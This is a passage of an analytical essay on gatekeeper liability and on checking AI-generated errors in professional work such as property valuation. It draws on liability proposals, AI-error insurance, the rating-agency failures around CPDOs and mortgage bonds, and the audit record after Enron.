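The due diligence defence that came up in *Hunt* protects accountants who investigated reasonably. In theory it should give them the right incentive, because they will keep checking until another hour costs more than the liability it avoids. Partnoy, writing in 2001, thought it failed in practice. Courts often misjudge how much checking was enough, especially when the work is complex and there are few precedents. Professional bodies also write the minimum procedures, so a firm goes through "fifty or so discrete steps" to protect its defence, whether or not the steps would find anything.

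One of his examples is Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and keeping a second set of books. The auditors could have found this only at great expense, and he thought a trial over whether they should have found it would do very little for society. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch writes that one known flaw of such rules is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

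AI work encourages the same kind of paperwork. Suppose a firm requires a human to review every AI draft, and the valuer ticks a box to confirm the review. The tick doesn't show whether the valuer looked up the three sales or only skimmed the draft, and an AI tool can write a convincing review note too. A copy of the land registry entry is better evidence, but many checks leave no such record. For example, reading a judgment to confirm a summary adds nothing to a lawyer's file.

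Under strict liability, a valuer pays for every wrong price that comes to light, however well the file documents the checks. The valuer therefore has a reason to choose the checks that find wrong prices. The lender would need to prove only that the price was wrong and caused its loss, which should improve its chance of recovering the money. The disadvantage is that a valuer who checked thoroughly but was unlucky also pays.

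### Coffee's cap and Partnoy's percentage

The law professor John Coffee proposed making auditors insurers of the accounts they certify. An auditor would pay investors' losses without proof of fault, up to a multiple of its highest recent annual revenue from the client that misled them. The usual example is ten times. The law would set this multiple as the minimum cap, and an auditor could offer a higher one. Coffee left lawyers out of the scheme.

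Partnoy's own plan would also remove the defence of reasonable investigation. Each gatekeeper would agree in advance to pay a percentage of whatever the client later paid investors in a settlement or judgment, and would publish that percentage. His example was 10%. The law would set a minimum, perhaps between 1% and 5%, or the amount of the gatekeeper's fee. Investors who won against the company would collect the gatekeeper's share without a second trial, except in disputes over which misstatements the gatekeeper had covered. Congress would have to change the law, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Hunt* shows that American courts are far from reading such a rule into the current one.

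Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, compared the two plans using figures that allow a worked example. In one study of 1,240 American companies, the average audit fee was $1.3 million and the average consulting fee was $3.2 million. The table applies those fees to three actual settlement sizes from securities class actions in 2002, assuming the auditor certified the false figures.

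| Client's settlement | Coffee: ten times the audit fee | Coffee: ten times audit and consulting fees | Partnoy: 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.8 million (median) | $6.8 million | $6.8 million | $0.34 million |
| $24.3 million (average) | $13 million | $24.3 million | $1.2 million |
| $490 million (largest) | $13 million | $45 million | $24.5 million |

For the average settlement, the auditor would pay $13 million under Coffee's plan, counting only audit fees, and $1.2 million under Partnoy's. At these fees, Partnoy's 5% share exceeds Coffee's payment only when the settlement is above $260 million. Partnoy argued that the average payment under the two plans need not differ much, but he compared Coffee's $13 million with whole settlements rather than the auditor's share of them. The share would have to be above 50% to match Coffee's payment in the average case.

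His stronger criticism is that a revenue cap doesn't grow with the harm. An auditor that has reached its cap has no further reason to prevent a larger fraud, whereas one that owes a percentage would still have more to lose. He also complained that an auditor would pay the same multiple of its revenue whether a scheme did $100 of harm or $100 million, but that describes a fine. Under a cap, the auditor would pay only $100 for the smaller scheme. The parties would also argue over the revenue figure, such as whether consulting fees count and which years to include, and auditors would have a strong incentive to understate it.

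Coffee worried mainly that paying a percentage could bankrupt an auditor. If a very large company lost $50 billion of its market value, a 10% share would be $5 billion. Partnoy replied that companies settle for a fraction of such losses, and that settlements above a few hundred million dollars were rare in 2004. Coffee also doubted that the four big audit firms would compete to offer more than the legal minimum. Partnoy hoped that smaller firms would use a higher percentage to win business, since investors can compare one published number more easily than hours worked or staff assigned. He took more seriously the objection that managers planning something risky might prefer an auditor with little at stake, so he wanted a legal minimum.

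### Applying the caps to a valuation

Both plans assume that a company has misled its investors. Under Partnoy's plan, the gatekeeper pays 5% of the damages and the company, as the wrongdoer, pays the rest. An AI error usually has no wrongdoer, so if the valuer paid 5% of the lender's loss, the lender would bear the other 95%.

In the example of the £100 check, the valuer currently stops checking when the tool's error rate falls to about 1.43%. Suppose strict liability raised its chance of paying for the £50,000 loss from 20% to 60% but limited its share to 5%. The valuer would then pay £2,500 each time it was liable, and would stop checking at any error rate below 9.5%. Its share would have to be about a third to keep its incentive to check as strong as it is now.

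Coffee's cap works very differently for different clients. If the client is a borrower who pays one £500 fee in a lifetime, the cap is £5,000, and the valuer stops checking once the error rate falls below 4.8%. If the client is a lender that pays the valuer £50,000 a year, as lenders in England may, the cap is £500,000. The valuer is then liable for the whole loss and keeps checking until the error rate falls below 0.48%. The cap is therefore least useful to the people worst placed to protect themselves. A cap tied to the size of the loan would avoid this, though neither Coffee nor Partnoy was writing about valuations.

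### Whether higher fees drive out the wrong clients

A gatekeeper that expects to pay more in liability will charge its clients more. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that when clients differ in their intentions, the higher price may drive out only the law-abiding ones instead of deterring those with something to hide.

Suppose an auditor has 100 clients, of whom ten are planning frauds, and it can't tell which. It expects to pay $1 million for each fraud, so it adds $100,000 to every fee. An honest company whose audit was worth $80,000 more than the old fee now leaves, while a company that expects to make $2 million from false accounts stays. Once the honest clients have gone, the auditor has to add $1 million to each remaining fee, and the fraudulent companies will still pay it.

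Hamdani also argues that liability makes gatekeepers monitor their clients. If the auditor spends $30,000 investigating each of the 100 companies and turns away eight of the ten frauds, it can spread that cost and its liability for the two remaining frauds over 92 clients. The added fee is about $54,000, and the honest companies stay. Whether strict liability does more good than harm depends largely on how well gatekeepers can find the bad clients, which varies by profession.

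Coffee answers that a cap limits the liabilities gatekeepers need to recover through fees. He thought the possible liabilities were so large that making gatekeepers recover them in full would cost too much. Partnoy replied that gatekeepers can often see warning signs even when they can't prove fraud. Ernst & Young, for example, received warnings about an accounting scheme at the hospital company HealthSouth nearly a year before it came to light. Its partners couldn't confirm the scheme, but they could have charged more or accepted a smaller share of the liability. A revenue cap makes it harder to respond this way, because an auditor that charges a suspicious client another $100,000 also raises its own cap by $1 million.

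Hamdani's problem is milder for AI errors because few clients want them, and fees may rise only modestly. At an error rate of 1.4%, a valuer who skips the check now expects to pay £140 in compensation per valuation. Under strict liability with no cap and a 60% chance of payment, it would spend £100 on the check and expect to pay £126 for the errors it missed, £86 more than now in total. The lender's expected uncompensated loss would fall from £560 to £84.

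According to an abstract that the torts specialist Robinette posted, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects more broadly that strict business liability for AI injuries would duplicate insurance cover on a large scale. Even if it made people safer, it could leave them worse off by raising their insurance costs by more than the added safety was worth. This objection is stronger the more of the loss the victim has already insured. A lender can build expected losses into its interest rates, but a family that overpays for a house has normally bought no protection against a bad valuation.

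### When the firm cannot pay

A rule that makes firms pay without fault works only if they have the money. Shavell (1986) showed that a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause takes too little care. Bauer (2026) writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the limit on liability is the capital a claimant can reach, whatever the court awards.

A valuation company with £8,000 in the bank, and owners whose savings a claimant can't reach, would lose at most £8,000 on a £50,000 claim. With a 60% chance of payment and an error rate of 1.4%, the £100 check would save it about £47 on average, so it wouldn't check. A firm with more than about £17,000 to lose would check.

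Low assets therefore act as an unstated cap on what a firm can pay, and clients rarely know how low it is. The rule could also favour thinly funded firms, which can undercut careful competitors because they don't need to charge for a liability they will never pay. A legislator who wanted strict liability would probably have to require firms to hold capital or insurance.

### Insurance for AI errors in 2026

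Professionals usually insure themselves against claims for bad work. The British call this professional indemnity insurance, and Americans call it errors and omissions cover. General liability insurance is a separate product that mainly covers injury, property damage and harms such as libel.

The AI exclusions that attracted the most attention in 2026 apply to general liability insurance. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy forms for American insurers, made three available from January. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The other two are narrower. One, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to personal and advertising injury. Insurers had asked for such forms, according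 to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and they choose whether to use them. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped Verisk write the forms, said he didn't know how many insurers had used them.

These forms would make little difference to the lender, whose loss is purely financial. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley would matter much more, because Berkley wrote it for errors and omissions policies, among others. It applies to the use of AI to create or distribute content, and also to a policyholder's failure to spot AI content that came from someone else. A valuer could therefore lose cover for a price that a subcontractor's chatbot invented. Another insurer, Hamilton, added AI exclusions to its professional liability policies as early as 2024, according to Insurance Insider's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*.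 The article suggests that the exclusions now appearing in lawyers' policies could spread, and notes that some insurers already apply them in several industries.

Many policies still don't mention AI, and a valuer with such a policy may be covered because nothing excludes the claim. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* warns that this isn't certain, since insurers drafted the existing wording before they had to think about software whose answers vary and are sometimes false. The insurer Chubb tells buyers to ask whether an AI-generated error falls within a policy's definition of "professional services". If the policy covers only services that the valuer performs, the insurer might argue that the invented price was not one of them, and the valuer could reply that signing the report was a professional service.

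Other insurers are selling cover specifically for AI errors. Ross (2026) reports that Testudo, a start-up backed by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, offers such policies and helps customers find and reduce their weak points. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, puts the limits on the new policies at eight figures (at least 10 million) for each insured organisation. That is plenty for a claim over one wrong house price, but it may not be enough for a large consultancy, because the limit applies to the total of all claims in a period.

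Underwriters worry about that total. Those at Lloyd's expect professional indemnity insurance to be affected most by a major AI loss, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Professional indemnity faces biggest impact from AI loss event, say underwriters* (2026). Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, write that underwriters may be willing to cover a person's failure to notice an AI error. Underwriters are less comfortable with a fault that produces hundreds of claims at once, as could happen if many valuers used the same tool.

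Insurers also lack a record of claims on which to base prices. Most AI lawsuits so far concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, and few resemble the lender's claim. Insurers are therefore trying to learn more from the firms themselves. The Lloyd's Market Association, the underwriters' trade body, studied the risk and wrote sample questions for underwriters to ask professional firms (*LMA report highlights impact of artificial intelligence on international E&O market*, 2025). The association wants firms to give a fair account of how they use AI and to talk to their insurers regularly, according to CIR Magazine's *Underwriters urged to adapt as GenAI transforms E&O exposures*. *AI and Policy Wordings*, Hopkins's (2026) talk to the association's forum in April, also had questions for the application form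 on its agenda.

An insurer that asks only whether a firm has an AI policy and trains its staff will reward the same paperwork that Partnoy wanted courts to stop rewarding, because answers on a form are a weak guide to what staff do. The insurer would learn more by looking up the sales listed in twenty finished valuations.

### When insurance weakens checking

A valuer saves no money by checking for errors if insurance covers every claim and the premium never changes. Partnoy recognized the same danger in his own plan, since liability would no longer deter gatekeepers who could insure all of their risk. He left the courts to set limits on that insurance. Some large firms had already agreed to share the risk by covering one another's biggest damages awards.

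Insurers usually leave the customer to pay part of each claim, called the excess. With a £5,000 excess, an error rate of 1.4% and a 60% chance of payment, the £100 check saves the valuer about £29. The excess would have to reach about £17,000 before the check covered its cost, the same amount an uninsured firm needs to have at stake. Many small firms would find an excess of that size hard to pay.

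A better solution is for the insurer to find out which valuers check. Each check saves the insurer about £294 in claims, so any discount between £100 and £294 would leave both sides better off. A single lender may struggle to make this bargain because it can't see the valuer's files, but an insurer can demand access to them as a condition of cover and spread the cost of an inspection over hundreds of valuations.

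Without inspections, careful firms may pay for careless ones. Suppose half the valuers check and half don't, and the insurer charges all of them the average cost of their claims, £273 per valuation. A careful valuer then pays £373 including the check, £100 more than a careless one. If the insurer could tell them apart, it would charge the careful valuer £126 and the careless one £420. The careful valuer would then pay £226 including the check, £194 less than the careless one.

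Bauer builds a model around this difference. A client can't see whether a firm's staff are still able to catch AI errors, but the firm can promise to pay a large sum if one gets through. The promise costs a skilled firm less, because it pays out less often, so clients can use it to tell skilled firms from unskilled ones. An insurer may cover part of the sum. In the model, the range of jobs for which the promise separates the two kinds of firm depends on

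*W* + (1 + *λ*) × *q* × *K*

where *W* is the firm's own money, *K* is the most the insurer will pay, *λ* is the insurer's mark-up and *q* is the chance that its audit reveals how skilled the firm is. The formula assumes that the firm and the insurer divide the risk in the best proportions. If the firm has £1 million, the insurer offers £10 million and the mark-up is 20%, the total is £1 million when the insurer never looks and £7 million when its audit works half the time. An insurer that doesn't look adds nothing, however much money it offers. Cover also weakens the firm's reason to keep its staff in practice, and audits remove part of that effect.

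In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer goes further and argues that a long loss of insurance could make courts permanently less willing to enforce large promises of this kind. He treats the January 2026 exclusions as such a loss. But those exclusions apply to general liability, and most of the promises he has in mind concern professional work, so exclusions like Berkley's would test his argument better. He says he knows of no court that has accepted the legal interest his argument depends on.

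Both papers are by one theorist, Bauer, and rely heavily on his own earlier models. He chose their figures rather than measuring them. He also founded and runs a compliance advisory firm and publishes a practitioner's book based on this research, so he could benefit if insurers began to ask for proof of human oversight. The basic point about inspection doesn't depend on his work, since it follows from the older economics of insurance and from the £294.

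The exclusions could improve checking in some firms. A valuer with £200,000 in the bank and no cover for AI errors is risking its own money again, so the £100 check is worth £294 to it. A valuer with £8,000 still won't check, and its clients lose the insurer that might have paid them.

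## What the rating agencies' record shows

Liability, caps and insurance would matter much less if the fear of losing customers were enough to make professionals check their work. Credit rating agencies are a good test of this because they sell little besides their reputation. Before 2010, investors' claims against them seldom reached trial in the United States, so reputation was the main check on their work. Some of their worst errors also came from computer models that nobody checked properly, which makes those errors a close precedent for AI errors.

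A *credit rating* is an agency's opinion, given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The safest bonds get AAA. Grades from AAA down to BBB- count as investment grade, and investors call anything lower junk. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, AAA investments have traditionally had a less than 1% chance of default.

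The company or bank that sells a bond (the *issuer*) usually chooses the rating agency and pays it. Banks, pension funds and insurers rely on the rating without paying for it. Regulations have limited many of these investors to investment-grade bonds, so a low rating can stop a sale. The agency's client therefore wants a high rating, while the investors need an accurate one.

### Mortgage bonds

Between 2004 and 2007 Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, gave investment grades to most American bonds backed by home loans, including subprime loans to risky borrowers. Rating complex products like these was profitable, and the three biggest agencies doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In July 2007, as more borrowers stopped paying, the agencies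 began to downgrade hundreds of these bonds.

The table gives the share of bonds originally rated AAA that the agencies had cut to junk by February 2010. The figures come from *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, which took them from the data firm BlackRock Solutions. Alt-A loans required little or no proof of the borrower's income.

| Loans behind the bonds | Issued in 2004 | Issued in 2005 | Issued in 2006 | Issued in 2007 |
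|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 11% | 53% | 93% | 91% |
| Alt-A, fixed rate | 10% | 73% | 96% | 98% |
| Prime, fixed rate | 3% | 39% | 81% | 92% |

These figures measure how far the agencies changed their ratings, not how much investors lost, since a bond can fall to junk and still pay in full. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) points out that, even among mortgage products, higher-rated bonds defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. That supports the order in which the agencies ranked the bonds. But people who bought AAA bonds were also relying on AAA to mean very little risk, and the agencies withdrew that opinion on nearly all the subprime bonds of 2006 and 2007.

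The Senate report gives several reasons why the agencies rated mortgage bonds so generously. Their models lacked relevant data on how mortgages were performing, and they didn't hire enough staff to review the bonds despite record revenue. They also failed to apply improved models to bonds they had already rated. Accurate ratings would have cost them money in the short term, because the banks that paid for the ratings could take their business elsewhere. In the first week of July 2007, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage bonds, almost as many as in an average month that spring. The following week it put 612 subprime bonds under review for a downgrade. A Moody's managing director wrote afterwards that the errors made the firm look incompetent, "or like we sold our soul to the devil for revenue".

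Investors couldn't easily punish the agencies by switching. By some accounts in the Senate report, the three largest produced about 98% of all ratings, and many investors needed a rating to satisfy a regulator whether or not they trusted it. More competition might not have helped either. Becker and Milbourn had earlier found that Moody's and S&P produced worse ratings as a third agency, Fitch, won more business. A firm has less reason to protect its future profits when competition is reducing them.

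deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, finds that the failed ratings of mortgage products probably damaged the agencies' reputation in their ordinary business of rating companies. The damage came after the losses, and it affected analysts who had not worked on the mortgage bonds as well as those who had.

### When the issuer pays

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share reports. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose to Moody's level.

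S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, either because it could expect a higher fee or because the issuer's credit was weak. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a change in the economy is an unlikely explanation. Jiang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that payment made S&P more generous, but weaker evidence that its ratings became less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before.

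Investors who pay for ratings can also want them to be high. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer that must set aside more capital for low-rated bonds gains when a higher-yielding bond gets a better rating. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for the highest rating, but argues that ending payment by issuers would not be enough to make ratings more accurate.

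The valuer in the mortgage example is in a similar position, because the borrower pays the fee and hopes for a figure that supports the loan.

### The bug in Moody's model

The two cases closest to an AI error involve *constant proportion debt obligations* (CPDOs), which banks began to sell in 2006. A CPDO paid investors a high fixed rate of interest for up to ten years. To earn it, the CPDO in effect sold insurance against defaults by the large companies in two market indices, covering up to fifteen times the money invested. If it lost money, it sold more insurance, up to that limit, and relied on the market recovering. ABN Amro, the Dutch bank that invented the product, compared this to doubling your stake in a casino after a loss. If a CPDO's value fell to a tenth of the original investment, it closed and investors lost roughly 90% of their money.

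Moody's had no model for constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), so it wrote one. By the end of 2006 it had used the model to rate the notes of twelve CPDOs. In January 2007 one of its New York analysts was working on a deal with an American investment bank and had to find out why the bank's model gave a different result. The cause was a coding error at Moody's, according to an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010). The error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale, for eleven of the twelve CPDOs. The notes of those eleven were worth just under $1 billion.

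Moody's corrected the code in February but did not change the ratings. One member of the rating committee wrote that he would rather accept favourable assumptions than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted not to downgrade the notes. They were performing well, and committee members could see no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. The members also worried about bad publicity and did not want to prove a competitor's criticisms right.

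The committee began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, blaming market conditions that had arisen since. The Financial Times made the bug public that May. Moody's then investigated and dismissed three managers. The SEC concluded that committee members had believed they could break the firm's procedures without detection. It didn't pursue a fraud case, because the committee had met in Europe and the link to the United States was uncertain.

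Concern for Moody's reputation gave its staff a reason to avoid errors, but also a reason to hide one once they had made it. Suppose a valuer discovers that its AI tool has been inflating prices for six months. Telling its clients would cost it £100,000 of future business, and it thinks there is a one in five chance that the error will come out anyway. Leaving damages aside, staying silent is cheaper on average unless exposure after a cover-up would cost more than £500,000. A rule that makes firms report known errors, with a penalty for silence, would change that calculation in a way that reputation alone may not.

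One analyst made the comparison that exposed the bug, working on one deal, so it can't have cost much compared with $1 billion of notes. It worked because someone else had built the other model. A valuer who asks the same AI tool twice gets a much weaker check, since both answers may contain the same mistake. A bank that wants a high rating isn't a neutral source, though.

### The figure that S&P did not calculate

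S&P rated ABN Amro's CPDOs with a model that typically simulated 100,000 futures. To earn AAA, the notes had to fail in fewer than 728. ABN Amro knew this, knew roughly how the model worked, and employed two former S&P employees. According to Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd*, the bank worked out assumptions that would produce AAA and pressed S&P to use them.

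The most important assumption was volatility, which measures how sharply the price of insurance on the two indices moves. S&P had used 35% for another product based on the same indices, but at 35% the CPDO failed the test. ABN Amro told S&P in five written messages that actual volatility had averaged 15%, when the true average was about 28%. S&P believed the bank and put 15% in its model. The judge found that S&P "could easily have done" the calculation itself, and that without this error no reasonable method could have produced a AAA rating.

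S&P also had to guess the future price of the insurance. It assumed an average of 0.4% of the insured amount for the first year and 0.8% for the other nine. With the lower price lasting two years instead of one, the notes failed, and the judge found no rational basis for S&P's choice. At least one person at S&P thought ABN Amro had, intentionally or not, "gamed" the model. Sellers could do the same to an AI valuation tool if they learned which words in a property description raise the figure.

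By October 2006 S&P had decided that a volatility assumption of 15% was too low and that 25% was needed. ABN Amro had recalculated the true volatility as 29%. S&P had also noticed that insurance had become too cheap for the bank's standard CPDO to earn AAA. ABN Amro was preparing notes for Australia, called Rembrandt 2006-3, which it described as a copy of an earlier set. S&P treated them as a copy, ran no model, and rated them AAA on 31 October. A senior analyst who had worked on the CPDO ratings wrote of "analytical bs at its worst".

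Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a company that took deposits from councils in New South Wales, bought the notes and sold about A$16 million of them to thirteen councils. The AAA rating was decisive for the councils. During the financial crisis the price of the insurance rose and stayed high, which makes a CPDO fail, and in October 2008 the councils got back less than 10% of their money. LGFS lost almost A$16 million on the notes it had kept. It also paid A$3.2 million to settle a claim over an earlier set of notes it had bought for an insurer.

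These losses total more than A$33 million. The court did not estimate what the missing calculation would have cost. If it had taken two days and cost A$5,000, it would have been worth doing even at a one-in-a-thousand chance that the bank's figure was wrong and the AAA rating depended on it, since the expected loss would still have been about A$33,000. At those odds, S&P would have had its own reason to check even if it had only a 20% chance of having to pay.

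The gap between what a professional pays and what others lose therefore doesn't fully explain why S&P skipped the check. If a gatekeeper's client pays only for good news, the cost of checking may also include the business lost when the check finds a problem. The court found that S&P believed the 15% figure, so the risk of losing business probably explains its failure to check better than a decision to deceive does.

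### Why the councils could sue

The councils had no contract with S&P, but according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), the appeal judges agreed that S&P owed them a duty of care. S&P's only job was to judge whether the notes would pay, and it knew that buyers were likely to rely on its answer. The councils couldn't repeat the analysis themselves and had no other source of information on the notes' creditworthiness.

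S&P did not know which investors would buy the Rembrandt notes, but the court held that it owed a duty to a definite class, the investors in those notes. The size of the issue and its ten-year term also made the possible loss easier for S&P to foresee. These limits address Cardozo's worry in *Ultramares* about unlimited liability to an unlimited number of people. The ruling would help the pension fund in the valuation example sue an agency that rated its mortgage bonds, since the agency grades the bonds for the people who buy them. It would help much less with a claim against the valuer, who wrote a report on one house for one lender.

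The judges also held that the AAA rating was misleading under Australian statutes because it implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for its opinion, and S&P knew that it didn't. They rejected the argument that the councils had been careless. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015), the case is believed to be the first in which a court entered judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct.

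At trial, S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each had to pay a third of the councils' losses. The appeal court narrowed the kinds of claim in which defendants can split damages this way. Naharnet's *Australian Court Upholds Landmark S&P Derivatives Case* reported that the three became 100% liable. When each defendant is liable for the full amount, victims can still recover everything from the others if one can't pay. This would matter to a lender suing a small valuer and a large maker of AI tools.

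### What American law changed

American investors found it harder to win. The agencies argued that ratings are opinions, which the First Amendment protects as free speech. Claimants then had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, which stopped most cases before trial. Carelessness like S&P's over the 15% figure would often not have been enough.

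The US government settled with S&P in 2015 and with Moody's in 2017. According to a Justice Department statement of facts, the conflict of interest in Moody's business model was generally understood, and Moody's had publicly acknowledged it. Investors who knew that issuers paid for ratings still bought the bonds.

Congress had already passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Under the Act, investors who sue an agency for securities fraud have to show only that it knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation of the bond. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies, and lets it suspend an agency's registration for a class of bonds if its ratings are inaccurate. Agencies must maintain and document effective internal controls over how they follow their rating methods. The SEC linked this duty to the Moody's case, where the committee had broken the firm's own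 rules. The duty covers all procedures and methodologies, so an agency that used an AI model to decide ratings would presumably need controls over that too.

One provision would have made the agencies liable as experts, as accountants are, for misstatements in the documents that issuers file when they sell bonds. It failed almost at once, because that liability applies only to experts who consent to appear in the documents, and the agencies refused. The rules required a rating in filings for bonds backed by assets such as loans, so the market for those bonds froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for them. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds left the ratings out.

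A legislator who wants professionals to answer for AI errors could meet the same response. It is most likely where a few firms do work that everyone needs, as the large rating agencies do. Valuers are more numerous, so a lender whose usual valuer refused to sign could probably find another.

### Whether liability made ratings better

Liability can make professionals look harder for errors, but it can also make them favor errors that nobody sues over. Investors sue rating agencies for ratings that were too high and hardly ever for ratings that were too low. Suppose a lender can sue a valuer for overvaluing a house, but nobody can sue for undervaluing it. A valuer unsure about a house worth $400,000 might sign for $380,000 to avoid a lawsuit, without looking up any sales. A lender that advances 80% of the valuation then lends $304,000 instead of $320,000, and the borrower has to find another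 $16,000.

To test how the agencies responded to the Act, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared ratings from before and after it became law. They used 26,625 ratings of bonds from American companies outside finance, issued between January 2006 and May 2012. After adjusting for differences between the companies, such as debts and profits, they found that the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

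They also compared the average fall in prices around a downgrade before and after the Act, without adjusting for those differences. Bonds lost 1.02% before the Act and 0.65% after it. Shares lost 2.46% relative to the market before the Act and 1.25% after it.

Investors presumably learn less from a downgrade if they react less to it. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies became more cautious without becoming more accurate. All four effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share of the market. Moody's and S&P had more future profit to protect there, so the pattern suggests they were lowering ratings to protect their reputations.

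The findings on junk ratings and false warnings depend on the statistical adjustments being right. In the raw data, average ratings rose after the Act and false warnings fell from 45% to 39%, because companies were recovering from the recession. Few junk bonds default within a year, so counting false warnings is close to counting junk ratings a second time, though a two-year limit gave similar results. More importantly, the law was meant to prevent overrated bonds from failing, but no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, before or after the Act. Dimitrov and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to products like mortgage bonds, where the worst failures happened.

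Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam reach a more favourable conclusion in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, using 1,180 rating events from 2003 to 2014. They separate the years before the financial crisis from the crisis itself, when downgrades moved prices most. Compared with the pre-crisis years, downgrades after the Act were more informative about simple companies but no more informative about complex ones, such as banks and firms with many lines of business. Dimitrov and colleagues include the crisis in their "before" period, which may explain part of the disagreement, although their results were similar after they adjusted for economic conditions. Francesca Toscano also found that ratings became more informative.

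Other research suggests that the agencies changed how they worked, partly to protect themselves. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies* (2022) finds that they waited for more quarters of good financial results before raising a rating. According to *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?*, they also applied their standards more uniformly, so their ratings lost some of the information that analysts' own judgement had added. Supporters of liability would hope for more evidence before an upgrade. But more mechanical ratings, though easier to defend in court, may give investors little information beyond what is in the company's accounts.

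The difference between simple and complex companies is the most useful finding for AI, because it is what we would expect from the reasoning about the £100 check. At a 1.4% error rate, that check prevents an average loss of £490. If the valuer's chance of having to pay rises from 20% to 50%, any equally good check that costs less than £245 saves the valuer money. The valuer still wouldn't make a £400 check, even though it would cost less than the loss it prevents. More liability should therefore improve work that is cheap to verify, such as sale prices and citations, well before it improves summaries of long judgments or valuations of unusual buildings.

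## What the auditors' record shows

Auditors face every pressure that the four views rely on. Investors can sue them, a regulator inspects their work, and a firm that damages its reputation loses clients. But the companies they check also choose and pay them, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Auditors' record is therefore good evidence of which pressures make a checker careful.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

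The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms in the world, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million for 2000, roughly half for the audit and half for consulting and other work. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. Clients were already leaving, and within months the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

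Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion a year, so Enron supplied less than 1% of it. Judged by revenue alone, keeping Enron was worth the risk only if the chance of the firm collapsing as a result was below about 0.6%. Either Andersen's leaders thought ruin was extremely unlikely, or the people making the decisions weren't weighing the interests of the whole firm. A partner whose main client was Enron would lose most of their practice if Enron left, but would share any damage to the firm's name with thousands of colleagues. The model of the £100 check doesn't cover this difference between a firm's interests and those of its staff.

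Auditors' conduct also depends on who hires them. Fox (2008), in *Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of John Coffee's book on the scandals of that period, agrees with Coffee that investors are too scattered to supervise auditors. Managers hire and fire auditors instead, so auditors come to serve the managers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made auditors report to a committee of independent directors rather than to the finance chief, but the company still pays them.

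### Why investors seldom sue auditors

American law is especially tough on auditors when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors don't have to prove that the auditor meant to mislead them, that they relied on the false statement or that it caused their loss. *IPO Gatekeeper Liability* (Strauss, 2025, preliminary draft) covers 3,805 of these offerings. Investors sued over 261 of them but named the auditor in only 16 cases. Strauss could identify just nine accounting firms that had contributed to a settlement.

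Good auditing might explain this, since only 16 of the companies corrected their accounts for fraud-related reasons within three years. But in more than 300 offerings, the auditor was engaged at the time in misconduct that its regulator later penalized, and investors named the auditor in only three of those, or about 1%. The misconduct may not have affected those companies' accounts, so the 1% is not an estimate of the chance of recovery, but it does suggest that poor auditing seldom leads to a claim.

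Strauss thinks audit firms rarely pay investors partly because they refuse to settle weak claims for small sums. The investors' lawyers, who earn nothing unless they win, would have to fund a long dispute over whether the auditor investigated properly, and they have largely stopped suing auditors. Lawyers who advise on share offerings told her that the defence of having investigated properly still matters to them. Firms may therefore be careful because their lawyers tell them to be, even though they rarely pay.

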